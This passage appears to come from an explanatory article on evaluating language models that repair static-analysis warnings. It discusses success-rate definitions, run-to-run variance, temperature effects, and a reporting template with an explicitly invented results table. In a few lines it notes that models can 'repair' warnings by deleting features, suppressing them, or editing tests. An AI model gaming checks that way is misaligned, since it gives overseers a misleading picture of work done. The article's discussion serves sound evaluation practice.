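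The number of warnings fell by 36.0% on average across models and projects. The largest drop on a single project was 71.5%, with Grok 3. Because this is the highest of many results, some of it is probably luck, and it doesn't show that Grok 3 is the best of the six models.

Patcas and Motogna also introduced a stricter measure, the Static Repair Success Rate, which is the proportion of syntactically valid repairs that resolve all the original warnings and introduce no new ones. This is a clear improvement on measuring the net reduction in warnings, because a model can't offset a new warning by removing two old ones. Deletions and suppressions could still count as successes, because the rate does not measure whether the repaired code kept its intended behaviour, which they then analysed separately.

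The definition does not fully specify the denominator. Suppose a model rewrites 100 functions, 80 of the results are valid code, and 40 of those have no warnings left. The rate is 50% if measured over valid repairs and 40% if measured over all attempts. If only valid repairs count, a model's score can rise because it fails to produce valid code for the difficult functions.

The rate also depends on how many warnings each function has. If a model repairs each warning independently with an 80% chance of success, it clears a function with one warning 80% of the time but a function with five only 33% of the time. A low rate on one project may therefore just mean its functions have more warnings each. A function that contains both a bug and a code smell also doesn't belong to a single category, so evaluators who want results by category need to count individual warnings as well.

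### Variation between runs

For SonarQube warnings, the overall result can vary by several percentage points between runs. Gonçalves and Maia ran each of eight configurations three times on Apache Commons Lang. The standard deviation between runs, a measure of their typical distance from the average, ranged from 1.9 to 7.9 percentage points.

| Best configuration of each model | Average fall in warnings | Standard deviation |
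|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 81.3% | 7.9 points |
| GPT-4-mini (the paper's name for it) | 70.4% | 7.5 points |

Gemini leads by 11 points. But if these averages and deviations are accurate and the runs are normally distributed, running each configuration once would put the wrong model ahead about one time in six. Three runs are also too few to estimate the deviations with much confidence.

Gonçalves and Maia's figures suggest that GPT-4-mini was more consistent than Gemini, although they describe Gemini as the more consistent model. Gemini's standard deviation averaged 6.5 points per configuration, compared with 4.9 for GPT-4-mini, and its results also varied more from one configuration to another. Results depended more on the project than on the model. Warnings fell by 69% on Commons IO and by 46% on Google Guava, while the two models' averages on Commons Lang were only seven points apart.

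Setting the temperature to 0 does not remove the variation. Er, İlhan and Kuran (2025), in *Analyzing the Instability of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4, now an old model, 20 short Python programs with known bugs. At temperature 0, it repaired 11 of them in all three attempts, seven in only some attempts, and two in none. The success rate is therefore 90% if one success in three attempts is enough, 55% if all three must succeed, and 70% for the average attempt, which is the rate a developer who gets one answer should expect.

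### A reporting template

A sound comparison gives every model the same warnings and keeps all of them in the denominator, so a timeout or an unusable answer counts as a failed attempt. The evaluator should also state:

- the analyser's version, mode and active rules, which have to be the same for both scans;
- the version of each model, the prompt, and the number of attempts allowed per warning;
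- every check a repair had to pass, by category if the checks differ, and whether the model could edit the tests;
- who judged which warnings needed a repair, and whether they knew which model had produced each revision.

It is easy to compare models without reporting how many attempts each one had. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve model-written code and found that few reported variance or gave the methods they compared equal amounts of computation. It also tested 66 methods on one model. Of these, 51 did better than a single attempt, but only one clearly beat simply generating several answers and keeping the highest-ranked one, which is about as many as chance would produce.

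At least one check should also be independent of the analyser. Kadam's tests compared feeding an analyser's warnings back to the model with the simple approach, using equal numbers of model calls. The feedback did better only on the analyser's own counts, and a model acting as a judge rated the resulting code lower.

The table below uses invented numbers to show how one model's results might look. The first ten rows come from the first of five runs. Each warning that needed a repair is counted in exactly one of the five outcome rows, from "repaired" to "left alone".

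| | Bugs | Vulnerabilities | Code smells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings given | 60 | 20 | 120 |
| Needed a repair | 54 | 16 | 114 |
| Repaired, passed every check | 40 | 9 | 92 |
| Attempted, failed a check | 8 | 5 | 12 |
| Removed by deleting a feature | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Suppressed | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Left alone | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| False positives correctly left alone or suppressed | 5 of 6 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 6 |
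| New warnings | 2 | 0 | 17 |
| Repair rate, with Wilson interval | 74% (61–84%) | 56% (33–77%) | 81% (73–87%) |
| Repaired in each of five runs, lowest to highest | 38–42 | 7–10 | 90–95 |

The pooled repair rate here is 141 of 184, or 77%, and the mean of the category rates is 70%. New warnings appear under their own category, which can differ from that of the warning the model was repairing.

A second table should give the same counts for each rule. If there are too many rules to print, the evaluator can publish a file with one line for each combination of warning, model and run, listing the rule, the source file and the outcome. Readers can then calculate whichever average they need, compare models on the same warnings, and calculate confidence intervals that account for several warnings coming from the same file.
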